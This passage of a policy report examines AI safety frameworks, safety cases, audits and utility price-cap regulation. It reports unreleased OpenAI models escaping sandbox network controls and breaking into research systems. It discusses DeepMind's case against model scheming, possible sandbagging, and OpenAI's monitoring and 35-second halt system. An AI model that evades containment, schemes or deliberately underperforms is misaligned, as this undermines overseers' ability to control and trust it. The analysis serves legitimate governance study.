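A bigger concern is that developers have a reason to keep the frameworks they publish under SB 53 modest and put more ambitious promises in documents they can change freely. California can fine a developer for breaking its SB 53 framework. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework covers practices that go beyond the law, which fits this incentive but also fits an ordinary wish to keep legal definitions out of technical work. Using separate documents only partly protects a developer, because SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

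### Why Anthropic rewrote its promises

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic said it would not train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable, which implied that it would pause if it could not build those measures in time. Eleven other companies later published similar frameworks. Anthropic also has a separate, less well-known compliance document, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI.

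Version 3, released on 24 February 2026, dropped the language about pausing. Anthropic's main argument was that one company cannot keep the risk low alone, and that if it paused while less careful rivals continued, they would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research.

Its other argument was that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so would trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. Suppose tests leave a 60 per cent chance that a model has crossed a threshold, and declaring it would cost $300 million in new security and lost time. If the company says the evidence is inconclusive, it saves the money, but readers of its reports underestimate the risk. A firm has the same incentive to leave a hazard out of its safety plan when the hazard would be expensive to address.

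Developers still sometimes declare that a model has reached, or may reach, a threshold. OpenAI says it has treated models as having crossed one when it could not rule this out. In August 2026, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported early evidence that the company's forthcoming model Astra might reach the Critical level for hacking. But that announcement came weeks after a serious security breach, when silence would have been harder to defend.

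A developer can remove its reason to hide that a model has crossed a threshold by letting somebody else make that judgment, or by requiring less of itself after the crossing. Anthropic mainly reduced its requirements. Its old policy required protection against theft by hostile states at higher levels, while the new one makes this a recommendation to the whole industry instead. Once a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, the old policy also required an "affirmative case" that Anthropic had made the risks acceptable. The new policy has a single threshold for research ability, a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one, and Anthropic no longer promises such a case.

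In return, Anthropic promised a Risk Report every three to six months assessing the overall risk from its models, including some that it uses only internally. It also publishes a list of safety goals that it describes as non-binding. It kept its existing protections and said it would try to match a rival's better safeguards if they cost about the same.

Critics reply that Anthropic weakened its commitments. Williams and Freund, whose first reaction was negative, point out that releasing a model in breach of a promise to pause would have drawn intense public scrutiny, more than a Risk Report that admits to unacceptable risk while defending the release. Other critics complain that Anthropic let people believe the promise was binding, although the old policy contained an escape clause. Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress. An outside party must review a Risk Report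 only if the model passes a very high capability threshold and Anthropic has removed significant parts of the report.

Williams and Freund eventually took a more favourable view, because they thought it better for a company to be honest about constraints than to make promises it would not keep. Outsiders probably learn more from the new policy, but it requires less of Anthropic. In Gujarat, more truthful pollution reports changed factories' behaviour only where the regulator was likely to act on them, and SB 53 does not require anyone to act on a Risk Report.

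### Reviewing a safety case from outside

Google DeepMind has published a safety case for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. It argues that the model could not cause severe harm by "scheming", which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. The argument has two steps:

1. To cause severe harm this way, a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation.
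2. Tests show that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) examined both steps. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the review for three months. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they began and could comment on a draft near the end. The reviewers saw no hazard analysis or detailed description of how DeepMind oversees the model internally. Each read the safety case alone before they met, to avoid groupthink. They then worked out how the model might cause harm, looked for counterexamples, and wrote three arguments against the safety case. They were trying to show that the model was unsafe, an approach they took from Nancy Leveson.

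The first step rests partly on the claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, so an AI would need exceptional stealth to do so. The reviewers found two counterexamples. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers. In 2012 a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. These cases show that great harm can happen before anyone reacts, so a saboteur might not need to stay hidden for long. Because both were accidents, they do not show that a saboteur would go unnoticed.

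For the second step, Barrett and colleagues judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini performs poorly on those tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacks the same abilities in real use. DeepMind had not ruled out that the model was deliberately underperforming. Developers are also working to improve some of the abilities the model must lack for the argument to hold, so a safety case like this needs to specify when it will expire.

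The safety case also left its scope unclear. It did not define severe harm or specify whether the "model" included tools and long-term memory. "Internal deployment" might have meant use by a few research teams or by a company of about 185,000 people. The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case when it decided to deploy the model or had written it only as research, in which case it was not a check on that decision.

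Even so, the reviewers found this safety case unusually explicit, which is why they could find so much wrong with it. They acknowledge that public criticism may discourage developers from publishing more safety cases. If so, outsiders would have to rely on vaguer documents, where faults are harder to find.

### Borrowing the name without the method

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces weaknesses in AI safety cases to the way AI researchers have borrowed the method. In aviation and nuclear power, engineers start a safety case while designing a system and keep it up to date until the system is dismantled. Most AI safety cases argue only that tests just before release found nothing dangerous. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful choices throughout its design, and passing the final tests is only part of the evidence.

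They also found departures in the arguments. One published template cites evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, but doesn't explain why the evidence justifies the claim. Another paper suggests turning safety-case arguments into fixed standards, which would remove the flexibility that regulators wanted safety cases to provide.

AI researchers justify safety cases by pointing to other dangerous industries. Feakins and colleagues argue that this justification fails if researchers leave out the techniques those industries use, and that the result may be "paper safety", a document that merely confirms a decision. Ryan Greenblatt argues that safety cases distort people's thinking and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues respond that a proper safety case involves collecting evidence about risk throughout development.

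Their criticism is persuasive, but the older industries are not a proven model, since nobody has shown convincingly that safety cases reduce accidents there. Most of the AI safety cases they criticise are research sketches that no company used to justify a release. And while engineers design an engine part by part, developers train a model and then have to discover what it can do, so a safety case for AI must rely more on testing. Still, some decisions during development clearly affect the risk, such as whether to remove information about weapons from the training data, and a safety case started just before release comes too late to influence them.

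### Safety cases beside a 35-second halt

OpenAI now wants safety cases to cover training as well as release. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI treats full safety cases as mainly a goal for now, calling them an "aspirational north star".

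OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* followed on 18 November. A model must now pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) from the Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞.

These changes followed a breach in July, when an unreleased OpenAI model being tested for hacking ability got around the controls that kept it off the internet. It broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, had already listed evading a developer's controls as a risk, but identifying the danger did not remove it, as with hazard H73 on the Nimrod.

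In September, during a training task that involved searching for information, another OpenAI model found a gap in the network settings and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the job after two and a half hours. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

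OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The system also stops the output if it fails. The halt acts on the computers that run the models, so it works even if a researcher left a stop function out of a program.

| OpenAI's measure | Type | How someone could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Governance Framework | Document | Compare its promises with what staff did |
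| Safety case for a training run | Document | See whether a weak one has ever stopped a run |
| Cutting training off from the internet | Control | Have strong models try to get out, as OpenAI does |
| Control Room | Control | Order a halt and time it |

The 35 seconds start only when someone decides to stop the job, so they aren't comparable to the whole two and a half hours in September. OpenAI says it now stops a job automatically when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, which removes the wait for a decision. But if detection still took 15 minutes, the model would have about 15 and a half minutes online, and faster detection would reduce the risk far more than cutting the 35 seconds to zero.

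A good safety case could combine these figures. In it, a team might claim that no model can stay online for more than five minutes, and support the claim with timings from surprise drills. If the team could not meet that limit, it would have to fix the monitoring or change the claim.

### What the documents cost

The best public figure for the cost of assurance comes from the review of DeepMind's safety case, which took four person-months. If each expert costs $600,000 a year, that review would cost $200,000, or 0.04 per cent of revenue for a developer that earns $500 million a year. Even if writing a safety case took 50 times as much work as reviewing it, it would cost $10 million, which is 2 per cent of the same developer's revenue and 0.1 per cent for a developer with revenue of $10 billion. These figures are illustrative because developers do not publish what share of their total costs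 goes to documents.

Waiting for a review probably costs a developer more than writing the safety case. If each week's delay to a new model cost $20 million, a 13-week wait would cost $260 million, or 26 times as much. Barrett and colleagues expect developers to want faster reviews. Starting the review while the model is still in training could shorten the wait, and Feakins and colleagues would favour this for other reasons.

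Staff time is also scarce. *Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026) studied a startup that makes AI products for industry. It had about ten people in development and related roles, and its leaders would spare staff for no more than a 90-minute workshop. Eight of the staff placed 14 requirements on a chart of effort and impact. The requirements came mainly from the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which are separate from the rules for frontier models.

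Staff rated technical documentation, data governance and formal risk management as high effort and low impact, a category labelled "Money Pit". They saw this work as serving auditors more than users or themselves. They rated automatic logging as high effort but high impact, because logs would let them trace what had happened when a customer reported an error. Seven of the eight agreed that governance requirements competed with product improvements for time and resources.

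The ratings come from one small company, where Jarvers was responsible for AI governance, and they measure what developers value rather than what protects the public. A record that seems useless to the person writing it may be essential to an investigator. The ratings are more useful for predicting how much effort developers will put into a document, since people who see no value in it are likely to spend as little time on it as they can. Uncertainty about the rules lowered some ratings. The EU had promised small firms a simpler template for technical documentation, but it was still unavailable 18 months after the law came in.

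### Racing without a regulated price

There is a stronger case that AI developers engage in box-ticking than in gold-plating or procedural inflation, because they have no captive customers to cover the cost of documents. A document that passes brings most of the legal benefit, while a more thorough one may reveal a problem that delays a release. SB 53 adds to this incentive because its fines are small and developers write their own promises.

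Competition also weakens promises directly. Anthropic gave its rivals' behaviour as the main reason for dropping its commitment to pause. According to a clause quoted by AiNews, OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. If every developer has such a clause, one such release could lead them all to loosen their requirements.

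Developers may also have reasons to write too much. A developer that could lose 3 per cent of its turnover under European law may well write more than it thinks useful, as British nuclear operators do when they cannot tell what the regulator will accept. Managers spending investors' money may worry more about blame than about the cost of another committee. Language models can now draft routine text for almost nothing, which lets a developer produce long documents just to meet formal requirements, so a 300-page framework would be poor evidence that anyone had thought hard about the risk.

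Developers have more reason to reduce risks to their own business than risks to other people. California's legislators dropped the kill-switch requirement, but OpenAI built something similar for its research systems after breaches had damaged its network and interrupted its training. American chemical companies in the Responsible Care programme likewise cut their accidents but not their routine pollution. A model that helps a stranger make a weapon may harm its developer far less than it harms the victims, so voluntary controls on that risk are likely to be weaker.

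Events in August 2026 count somewhat against the prediction of box-ticking. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI had paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards, citing the July breach and evidence that Astra might reach the Critical threshold. The Preparedness Framework may therefore have influenced an expensive decision, although the breach alone might have led to the same pause.

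## Outside audits of AI developers

Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have promised to hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026. They signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI) on 29 September. The promise is voluntary, and Duball describes the result as a self-regulatory framework in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

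### What the Accord asks for

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. A developer first needs controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended. An internal team then checks that the controls work, and an independent outsider assesses them again. Finally, a committee of independent board members receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

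The Accord originally had no deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists those the companies agreed with the administration on 3 December. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. By 31 January 2027 each company is to have minimum standards for those controls. The commitment on the board committee is weaker, as the companies "will aim" to have it meet by the end of January, in the White House wording quoted by The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

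A company may therefore hire its auditor a month before it has standards to audit against. The auditor could use that month to point out gaps in the draft standards, but an auditor that helps write them will later judge its own work.

Each company hires its own auditor, as Gujarat's factories did before the experiment there. Mascellino mentions no right for the auditor to see particular models, records or staff, so access will probably depend on each contract. The auditor's task is more promising, because assessing whether controls work means testing what the company does in practice. For example, an auditor could order a halt at OpenAI and time it. But a bad finding goes only to the company's own board. The Accord creates no legal duty. President Trump called it morally binding but also said that AI firms should police themselves.

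Anthropic chose Accenture, a large consultancy, to carry out third-party safety evaluations, according to Chen (2026), *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations*, published in September. Accenture has a commercial interest in Anthropic's success, because the two companies announced a partnership in December 2025 to sell Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to businesses. Critics have attacked some specialist evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much work on AI risk, according to Curi (2026), *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*. A commercial tie is the more direct threat to an audit, because the developer can threaten to end the partnership.

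### Illinois and California

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, adds outside audits to the kind of safety documents that California and New York require. How much an audit achieves depends on the standard the auditor applies. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan for federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), distinguishes two tests. In compliance assurance, the auditor checks whether a developer follows its published framework. In adequacy assurance, the auditor checks whether the framework is good enough. A developer that promises only "appropriate" security could easily pass the first test and fail the second.

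On 9 September 2026, OpenAI's head of global affairs endorsed two California bills on AI auditing that had passed the legislature and were on their way to the governor (Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). SB 813 would set up a process for designating independent organisations qualified to assess AI risks. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register and would set rules on their independence, transparency and accountability.

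Under SB 813 as it stood in April, participation was voluntary, and developers verified by an approved organisation could gain some protection from lawsuits, according to *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026). That protection gives developers a reason to volunteer, but it also weakens their incentive to pay for safety work that the auditor cannot see. ARI would give developers no legal protection for passing an examination.

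The *FRONTIER Act*, a July 2026 bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would put the development and deployment of frontier AI under federal oversight.

### New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City has required audits of some AI systems since July 2023. Local Law 144 bars employers from using software to screen job candidates, or employees being considered for promotion, unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that they use the software.

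The employer or the software's vendor chooses and pays the auditor, who cannot have a financial interest in either. Working mainly from data on past candidates, the auditor calculates an impact ratio: one group's selection rate divided by that of the group selected most often. If the software passes 40 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The audit tests results instead of paperwork, but the law sets no minimum ratio. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.3 has complied and may keep using the software, although other discrimination laws still apply. An employer that skips the audit risks a fine of up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use counts as a separate violation.

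Few employers have published audit reports or notices to candidates. For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 (4.6 per cent) and notices from 13.

The other 373 employers were not necessarily breaking the law, which covers only software that substantially assists or replaces human judgment. Each employer decides whether its software does. An employer that gives a recruiter the final say may conclude that it needs no audit, and it does not have to publish that conclusion. If 10 per cent of the 391 employers used covered software, 18 reports would mean that nearly half of those employers complied. If 60 per cent did, the compliance rate would be below 8 per cent. A bad audit result could also help a rejected candidate sue, so some employers may prefer to risk a small fine.

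In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of how New York City enforces its law on hiring software. The city's consumer and worker protection department relied mainly on complaints, and had received two in about two years. The Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring software to the city's helpline, and three-quarters of the calls never reached the department. The department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies.

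Complaints were likely to be rare because rejected candidates seldom know that software made the decision. A rule for AI developers can avoid some of these problems by naming the companies it covers, as the Accord does, and by requiring any company that claims an exemption to publish its reasons. But the Accord has no equivalent of New York's public summary, and its auditors report to the board.

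### Four levels of assurance

Two audits of the same developer can differ greatly in what they could have found. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how much confidence an audit deserves.

At AAL-1, the best of current practice, an auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can mainly judge a particular system. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more confidential information, relies less on the company's statements, and examines the whole company. Examining the whole company matters because a model can do harm before its release, as in OpenAI's July breach. At AAL-3 the auditor takes still less for granted, and at AAL-4 the auditor can rule out serious deception. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at either of these two levels. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2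 soon for the leading companies.

Brundage and colleagues also propose that each audit finding list its assumptions and expire when one of them no longer holds, because a developer may change a model, its tools or its safeguards within days of an audit. They would combine occasional deep reviews of things that change slowly, such as how the company makes decisions, with reviews after major releases or incidents and automatic monitoring of the rest. However, Krywko warns in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

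A label such as AAL-2 describes what the auditor could examine but doesn't show that the auditor examined it carefully. QinetiQ had access to the Nimrod reports and did not read them. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that audits could become a checkbox exercise, and propose a separate body that would inspect auditors and could withdraw their accreditation.

### Whether auditors can talk to staff

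Documents often fail to show how people work, so an auditor needs to question staff. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, note that auditors at AAL-2 and above would have authority to do this during an engagement lasting months. Existing standards require much less. Certification to ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, confirms that management processes exist, and both Anthropic and OpenAI hold it. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for outside evaluators, covers access to systems, data and documentation but does not require access to the people who built them.

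A dispute at OpenAI shows why such access needs clear rules. On 9 October 2026 the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on sensitive information. The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that the company objected to the manner of communication with METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing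 openly about safety.

Outsiders cannot settle who is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what the policies allowed. A developer has good reason to keep secrets, because rivals could copy a leaked training method and attackers could exploit a leaked weakness. But if staff believe they could lose their jobs for talking to an evaluator, the evaluator will hear only what managers have approved, even if the company never intended that.

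A contract could prevent much of this uncertainty by naming the subjects that staff may discuss, letting the auditor choose whom to interview without a manager present, and binding the auditor to secrecy. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on site. The contract would give a clear defence to an employee who kept to its terms and to a company that dismissed someone for ignoring them.

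Bodkin and colleagues would also audit how well staff understand their work. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI say that AI now writes at least three-quarters of their new code. A person can approve code without understanding it. In a comprehension audit, an independent examiner picks a piece of work, such as a change to how a model learns, and the people responsible explain it without help from AI. They must thoroughly understand its design and behaviour, but they do not have to explain model behaviour that nobody in the industry can explain. If they fail, dependent work stops until they fix the problem.

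Such an audit would be hard to pass with an AI-drafted document. But nobody has yet shown that this kind of audit reduces risk, and people can understand a design thoroughly and still miss a flaw in it. Staff may also spend time preparing for the audit that they could have spent testing the change.

### When auditors compete to be careless

Private auditors competing for developers' business may do so by being lenient. Under one proposal, called regulatory markets, the government would set safety targets and require developers to hire a licensed private regulator to show that they meet them. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models how these private regulators would behave.

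Each regulator first decides whether to invest in good staff and tools. A careful regulator often detects unsafe work, while a careless one detects none. Developers see which kind they face and then decide how safe to be. Skipping safety work lets a developer reach the market first, so many will skip it unless a careful regulator is likely to catch them.

Suppose careful work costs a regulator $2 million more per developer, and developers behave safely only under a careful regulator. The government can pay $5 million per developer in three ways.

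| When the government pays | Careful regulator earns | Careless regulator earns |
|---|---|---|
| Always | $3 million | $5 million |
| Only for catching an unsafe developer (a "bounty") | −$2 million | Nothing |
| Always, unless it finds that the regulator missed unsafe work ("vigilant" pay) | $3 million | Nothing, if the government finds every miss |

A flat payment rewards careless regulators because the government pays them the same as careful ones. A bounty for catching unsafe developers also fails, because a careful regulator deters unsafe work and so has nobody to catch and earns no bounty. Vigilant pay works because it rewards the regulator for deterring unsafe work as well as for detecting it.

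Vigilant pay also depends on the government's own checks. Let g be the payment, k the extra cost of careful work, and q the chance that the government discovers a miss. A careful regulator earns g − k and a careless one expects to keep (1 − q)g, so being careful pays only if

qg > k

If g is $5 million and k is $2 million, the government must discover more than 40 per cent of misses. It could raise the payment instead, but Bova and colleagues warn that generous incentives can lead to over-regulation when risks are low.

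The model contains 50 regulators and 50 AI companies, far more than the handful at the frontier, and its developers can tell exactly how careful each regulator is. It shows what these incentives would lead to under those assumptions, but provides no evidence about real auditors. The government pays the regulators in this example, while under the Accord the developer hires the auditor. A careless auditor could therefore save money on the work and also be more attractive to its client.

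### A supervised industry body

Mark Thomas would replace competing auditors with one compulsory body, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. Brokers have to join FINRA to trade, so they can't choose a more lenient regulator.

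His main argument is that if every developer had to meet the same rules, none would fall behind competitors by following them. Anthropic gave racing as its reason for dropping its promise to pause. An industry body could also pay experts market salaries and update its rules faster than legislators could.

In July 2026 Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, called for a body of this kind, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly helped develop a similar plan (Thomas, 2026, *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*). In September, leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a standards body to test models before release (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*).

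ARI trusts private examiners less. It believes no healthy market for them exists yet, and wants the government to examine every developer until one does.

| Question | Thomas's industry body | ARI's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects the examiner? | Nobody has a choice, because the body's own staff examine every member | The government examines at first; later each developer picks one private examiner per type of risk and the government assigns another |
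| Who pays? | Companies that supply computing power, through a levy | Developers pay private examiners through a fund that the regulator runs |
| What can examiners see? | Choice of data, training and monitoring after release, including for internal models | Models in public and internal use, and safety practices |
| Do they test practice? | Yes, with safety tests that a model must pass before use | Yes, with tests of models and inspections of the company |
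| What follows a bad finding? | A settlement, or extra testing, fines or suspension, with appeals | Government penalties, and in an emergency a halt that a court reviews |

ARI's use of two examiners resembles the rechecks in Gujarat. If the examiner chosen by the developer finds nothing and the one chosen by the government finds a serious fault, the regulator investigates the difference and can withdraw an examiner's accreditation, so a lenient examiner risks losing its business. Both examiners could still miss the same fault, so the government would also keep doing some examinations itself.

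An industry body's members could run it for their own benefit. To prevent this, Thomas would give independent governors a majority of two or three seats on the board, and let the supervising agency write a rule itself if the body failed to. FINRA has had scandals despite being supervised, including its failure to stop Bernie Madoff's fraud. Thomas argues that a dozen AI companies would be easier to watch than thousands of brokers, but concedes that each would have far more political influence.

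The supervisor may not be independent either. Thomas would build the supervising agency around a federal centre in the Commerce Department that tests AI models. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) described concerns about the centre's independence because its staff had begun reporting informally to a White House office. Thomas expects any supervising agency to be under political control, so relies on the industry body's board for independence.

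He also objects to regulatory markets because the government would have to repeat the auditors' technical tests to know whether they were valid. He suggests that an industry body that kept outside auditors could avoid this by setting process-based requirements. These are easier to verify, but they could bring back the problem of empty procedure. The government could instead repeat only a sample of the tests, which would keep the auditors' attention on the models.

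### What auditors gain from longer audits

An auditor paid by the day earns more from a longer audit, as consultants do from a longer nuclear safety case. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticises what the headline calls a "giant loophole" in the Accord and asks who audits the auditors. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, as the article discloses. Staff of METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, which test AI systems or other products, contributed to *Frontier AI Auditing*. Its case for deeper audits may well be right, since AI systems change quickly, but deeper audits would also bring such organisations more work.

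Paying auditors a fixed fee removes their reason to prolong an audit but gives them a reason to cut corners, so their work also needs to be rechecked. Requiring auditors to explain how each extra test could change their conclusion is another safeguard. A developer's board could then refuse a fifth review of the same policy while still paying for a first attempt to break out of the company's test environment.

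ARI would also cap the share of an examiner's revenue that comes from any one developer. Such a cap is hard to meet with so few clients. An auditor that worked only for the Accord's six companies, and was paid equally by them, would get about 17 per cent of its revenue from each. A cap of 10 per cent would force it to find other business. Large consultancies already have plenty of other business, but some of it may come from selling the developers' products.

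### Whether audits favour large developers

Much of an audit's cost is the same for a small developer as for a large one. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer earns roughly $1 million a year, so ten of them working for six months would cost about $5 million. That is 0.05 per cent of the annual training budget for a developer that spends $10 billion, but 5 per cent for one that spends $100 million.

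The second developer would be at the bottom of the range that ARI wants to regulate. ARI's plan covers only companies that have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year and have trained or begun training a model with at least 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. Thomas argues that compliance costs hardly protect incumbents, because frontier models already cost billions of dollars in computing power. His argument is convincing for the six companies in the Accord but less so for a company just above ARI's threshold, which might hold down its spending to avoid being covered.

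The supply of auditors may matter more than their fees. If six of the world's richest companies hire auditors before the end of December, a smaller developer that needs one in January may have to wait, and the delay could cost it more than the fee.

Large developers also have an interest in where legislators set the threshold for regulation. OpenAI wants federal rules to cover only a handful of well-resourced laboratories, which would spare startups the cost. But Thomas would give companies above the threshold votes on the rules as well as duties. He warns that incumbents would try to set the threshold to their own advantage, so he would leave it to the supervising agency.

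## Paying for results through price caps and performance standards

A regulator can reward a firm's results instead of checking how it works, and leave the method to the firm. Utility regulators have tried this since the 1980s, partly to stop the unnecessary investment that rate-of-return regulation encourages.

### Inflation minus X

In 1982 the British government was preparing to sell British Telecom (BT), which still had a monopoly on local calls. Officials wanted to limit its rate of return, while one of the prime minister's advisers preferred a profits levy that varied with output. The minister asked the economist Stephen Littlechild to evaluate both. Littlechild (2024) recalls in *Incentive Regulation from the Inside* that he instead proposed a limit on prices, adapting an idea that BT's financial advisers had put forward for a bond.

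Under a price cap, a firm may raise its average price each year by no more than inflation minus a number, X. The government set X at 3 for BT, so if inflation was 5 per cent, BT could raise its prices by up to 2 per cent. The regulator fixes X for several years, usually five, and the firm keeps whatever it saves in that time.

Regulators soon adjusted the formula for costs that firms could not control. British Gas spent nearly half its money on gas, at a price it did not set. According to the World Bank's *Has Price Cap Regulation of U.K. Utilities Been a Success?*, the formula therefore passed changes in that price straight to customers.

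Suppose there is no inflation and two electricity distributors each collect £100 million a year, which just covers their costs, including the return that shareholders require. One has a five-year price cap with X set at 2, while the other's regulator resets prices every year to match costs. Each distributor could cut its costs to £90 million a year by reorganising its repair crews.

| Year | Capped firm collects | Capped firm's costs | Capped firm keeps | Rate-of-return firm keeps |
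|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £100.0 million | £90 million | £10.0 million | Nothing |
| 2 | £98.0 million | £90 million | £8.0 million | Nothing |
| 3 | £96.0 million | £90 million | £6.0 million | Nothing |
| 4 | £94.1 million | £90 million | £4.1 million | Nothing |
| 5 | £92.2 million | £90 million | £2.2 million | Nothing |

The capped firm keeps about £30 million of the £50 million it saves, and its customers get the other £20 million through lower prices. At the next review the regulator can cut prices to match the lower costs. If the firm does nothing, it loses about £20 million, because its prices fall anyway. The rate-of-return firm would have to pass on the whole £50 million, so it has no financial reason to reorganise its crews.

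The incentive weakens as the next review approaches. A firm that finds the same saving at the start of year five keeps it for only one year, so it may prefer to wait until after the new cap is set. At the review, the regulator usually sets a new price based on the firm's costs and a reasonable return on its capital. This makes a price cap much like rate-of-return regulation with a long delay between reviews, and Public Utilities Fortnightly warned British regulators not to ignore this link.

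Under a price cap, a firm also gains as much from cutting useful work as from cutting waste. If a safety inspection and an unnecessary committee each cost £1 million a year, dropping either one benefits it equally.

### Why capped firms still preferred equipment

The early British price caps left firms with a bias towards capital spending because regulators treated operating and capital costs differently. According to lecture slides by the economist Schrimpf, the regulator could estimate fairly well what an efficient distributor should spend on running its network, but capital costs were harder to judge because they vary by place and year. The next cap therefore depended on how much the firm expected to invest.

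Suppose a substation is overloaded. The firm can buy £10 million of equipment, or pay nearby factories £8 million to use less power at busy times. Neither is in its budget. Payments to the factories count as an operating cost, and the firm bears all £8 million until the next review. If it buys the equipment, the regulator will probably add it to the firm's asset base then, and customers will repay the cost with a return. The firm therefore has a reason to buy the equipment, although it costs £2 million more.

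Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, tried to get more honest forecasts of capital costs by offering firms a choice of contracts. A firm that accepted a lower capital allowance could keep more of any saving and expect a higher return. Ofgem later combined operating and capital costs into one budget for total expenditure, or "totex". The firm and its customers share any overspending or saving in the same proportions for both kinds of cost. If the firm's share is 39 per cent, paying the factories costs it £3.1 million and buying the equipment costs it £3.9 million, so it now prefers to pay the factories.

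Ofgem also adds a set share of totex to the asset base. If that share is 70 per cent, £7 million of every £10 million goes into the asset base whether the firm buys cables or hires engineers. This removes much of the firm's reason to favour equipment. But if the allowed return exceeds its cost of capital, the firm still has a reason to seek a larger budget, because it earns more when Ofgem approves more spending of any kind.

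### The network controls of 2026

Ofgem's current system is RIIO ("Revenues = Incentives + Innovation + Outputs"). The third round began on 1 April 2026 and runs for five years. It covers gas networks and the high-voltage lines that carry electricity over long distances. In its *RIIO-3 Final Determinations Overview Document* (2025), Ofgem approved £28.7 billion of spending in advance: £14.8 billion for local gas networks, £10.7 billion for electricity transmission and £3.2 billion for gas transmission.

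Ofgem attaches several kinds of reward and penalty to what the companies deliver:

| Tool | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Licence obligation | A company that misses a minimum standard may face enforcement | A duty for the gas transmission company to support national planning |
| Price control deliverable | Customers get money back if the company does not deliver the work | A specific project in the company's budget |
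| Financial incentive | The company gains or loses money according to its performance | Faster repair of gas leaks |
| Reputational incentive | The company's performance affects its reputation but not its revenue | Outputs that are hard to measure or value in money |

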